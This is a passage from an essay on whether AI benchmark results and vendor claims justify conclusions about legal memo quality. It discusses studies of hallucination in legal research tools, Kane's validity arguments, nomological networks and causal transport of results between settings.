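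The test also doesn't show that the developer's benchmark predicts defects. The firm tested one application, so the model's score was the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why some memos had defects and others didn't. To find out whether the score is predictive, the firm would have to give the same requests to several systems with different benchmark scores.

### Why two supported steps may not join

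People often reach a conclusion about work by combining studies that different people did for different purposes. Reynolds's main point is that two studies can each support their own conclusion without together supporting the one drawn from both.

In one of his examples, a model answers 90% of a benchmark's legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from an application that searches for the law itself. Multiplying the 10% of wrong answers by the 1% of missed citations doesn't show that only one memo in a thousand will be defective, because neither study measured how often the application leaves out a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers' study counted only made-up citations. Suppose the application omits a controlling case on 20%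 of requests. If nothing in the draft reveals the omission and the lawyers aren't told to search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will be defective, even though both percentages are still correct.

An evaluator can find this gap by comparing the two records field by field, but sometimes the fields match and the steps still don't join. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft, and Z the state of the memo after review. For a given population of systems and requests:

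P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The chance of the final outcome, given the benchmark score, is a sum over the possible states of the draft. Each term is the chance of that state given the score, times the chance of the outcome given both the state and the score.

A study of how benchmark scores relate to drafts supplies P(D | B). A study of review usually supplies only P(Z | D), the chance of the final outcome for a draft in a given state, averaged over systems. We can safely use this average as a shortcut if the benchmark score doesn't help predict the final outcome once we know the state of the draft. This condition is called the conditional independence of Z and B given D. If it fails, the shortcut gives the right answer only when the errors happen to cancel.

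Suppose a high-scoring and a low-scoring system each draft 100 memos, and reviewers never spoil a sound draft. The high-scoring system's defects are mostly missing authorities, which reviewers find hard to notice. The low-scoring system's defects are mostly invented citations, which are easy to catch, and reviewers catch 45 of its 50 defects, or 90%.

| System | Defective drafts | Defects expected from the 90% catch rate | Defects that actually remain |
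|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Low-scoring | 40 | 4 | 1 |

The shortcut ranks the two systems in the wrong order, even though the researchers measured the draft defects and the average catch rate correctly. Reynolds accepts that "defect" was too coarse an outcome, that recording omissions and inventions separately would have exposed the problem, and that a finer description is a good repair. But the evaluator can make this repair only if she already suspects that the distinction matters and the researchers have kept the data she needs.

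### Legal research tools that promised not to hallucinate

Companies that sell legal research tools have made a similar inference, from the design of their products to the reliability of the answers. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content of its Westlaw database. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that the companies had published no evidence for this inference.

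The researchers publicly registered 202 legal questions before putting them to the tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third. All three did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, so retrieval helped. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

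A database of real cases includes cases that later courts overruled. Lexis+ AI presented an overruled rule as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations involved reasoning errors, often about documents that seemed relevant. Better searching alone would have left many of the Westlaw tool's errors in place.

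Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test the companies' claims, and they warn that their figures don't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. They ran the tests in the spring of 2024. Both companies disputed the findings and have since released newer products, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out. The study is strong evidence that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations, but a lawyer can't use it to estimate how often today's tools go wrong.

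Later results for other products are more encouraging. *VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The products were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But none of the four came from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, and the questions were also different, so the difference between the two studies' error rates doesn't measure progress.

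Review by a lawyer doesn't always supply the missing step either. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer's staff produced the first draft of a brief with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool, and the lawyer then worked on it for six hours. The brief cited real authorities but attributed three invented quotations to them and misstated what the court had decided in two earlier cases. Checking that every cited case exists would not have caught these errors. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which the cited authority must support the statement for the right jurisdiction, date and court.

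*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. More than half, 1,264, date from 2026, so the problem persists. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI.

### Validity arguments, networks and causal diagrams

Reynolds builds on the work of Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing. Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, rather than the test itself. A reading test might be a sound basis for placing pupils in classes but a poor one for judging their teachers. To validate an interpretation or use, people first set out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the answers to the conclusion, then check that this argument is coherent and complete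 and that its assumptions are plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply this approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, and note that more general conclusions require stronger conditions and more evidence.

The main rival approach starts from the meaning of the capability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that Kane's method does little to help researchers work out what a word like "reasoning" means when applied to a model. He prefers to use a nomological network, an idea the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. This is a set of expected relations between an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, and various tasks and other attributes. In people, for example, psychologists expect reasoning to go with working memory and to be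 largely independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers would write down such a network before building a benchmark, then check whether the correlations among models' scores match the network.

If the scores don't fit the network, either the benchmark or the network could be wrong, and there is no simple rule for telling which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but always doing so would protect a theory about people from any evidence about models. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may differ from the human one.

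Reynolds replies that the law firm doesn't need a definition of reasoning, because its claim is about defects in memos. Even if a network showed convincingly that the model can reason, the firm still wouldn't know whether its lawyers would catch the application's mistakes. This seems right for the firm, but not for a developer who announces that a model can reason, since readers will draw all sorts of conclusions from the word "reason". Freiesleben allows that the two approaches can complement each other, with the network supplying the theory and Kane's method dealing with use.

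Where the claim is about causes, there is a more exact method. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually list threats to carrying a result elsewhere, and rarely state the assumptions that would permit it. In their example, researchers run a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the researchers can weight the effect at each age by New York's mix of ages:

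P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here z is age, do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment, y is the outcome, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment cures 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. It would then cure 16% of patients in a population where 30% are older, and 22% in a population where 60% are older.

The same formula can mislead if the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. New Yorkers with a certain level of skill might be older than people in Los Angeles with the same level, and so respond differently. The recorded data can look identical in cases that call for different formulas, so researchers need to know why the cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim have them draw a diagram of the causes and mark each mechanism that may differ between the cities. By leaving a mechanism unmarked, the researchers explicitly assume that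 it is the same in both. If they mark every mechanism, they can't infer anything about New York from the trial in Los Angeles.

The law firm could reason similarly about a second office where 80% of the requests concern reasonable notice. With the invented rates for normal searches, the expected defect rate there is 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 9% = 7.3%. This assumes that each type of request has the same defect rate in both offices, which would be false if the second office's lawyers reviewed memos less carefully. Goodman would point out that leaving a mechanism unmarked in the diagram is itself a projection. The diagram doesn't justify that projection, but a critic can use it to see exactly which assumption to dispute.

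### Does the audit help?

Kane's method already requires people to state and support every assumption in an argument, including the assumption that one step leads to the next. Reynolds concedes this and defends the audit on practical grounds. Developers, firms and outside evaluators now produce evidence about AI systems separately, and someone puts it together later. Kane's remark that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link assumes that there is a chain, and the audit gives people a routine way to check whether there is one. The contribution is modest, but the advertisements for legal research tools suggest that it is useful.

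A more troubling objection is that an evaluator can narrow a failing claim until it passes. Of the 200 reasonable-notice memos under normal search, 182 had no defect. The firm could search for a description that fits at least 99 of these and none of the 18 defective ones, perhaps a range of salaries combined with certain industries. Ninety-nine memos without a defect give an upper bound on the defect rate just below 3%, so the narrower claim would seem to meet the tolerance. But as with the Tuesday rods, some description will fit if there are enough to choose from. The bound is worthless here because it holds only if the firm chose the claim before seeing the results.

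Reynolds therefore wants the firm to register any narrower fallback claim in advance, and wants outsiders to check. He admits that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a firm can also start with a claim too narrow to be of much use. LexisNexis later said that it promised only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". If this means that every link opens a real case, an answer could meet that standard and still misdescribe the case. The original advertisement also specified linked citations, but a lawyer in a hurry could easily have taken it to mean that the answers were reliable.

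Registering several claims also gives the firm more chances to meet a tolerance by luck. If the true defect rate were 3% for all four combinations of request and search, each would meet the tolerance about 1.6% of the time, so the chance that at least one did would be at most about 6.5%. A firm that wants to keep the overall risk below 5% needs a stricter bound for each claim.

Nobody has yet shown that such audits lead to better decisions. The law firm's results are invented, and Reynolds's simulations show that quantities people tend to confuse can differ, but not how often they do. An evaluator could also fill in every field and still rely on a poor list of authorities. Reynolds suggests comparing evaluators who use the audit with others who don't, to see which group detects more failures and revises more of its claims. Following the approved uses for a year would also help, since a group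 might revise many claims without making them more accurate.

The cost of an audit depends on how much a firm wants to claim. Filling in the five fields twice and comparing the two versions is mostly clerical work. Finding the defeaters and preparing lists of authorities for 400 requests takes experienced lawyers a long time. Reynolds would let a firm with less money or less at stake check some closed files, run the application alongside ordinary work for a while, and authorize a narrower use. The firm would record omitted authorities and rare failures as unresolved.
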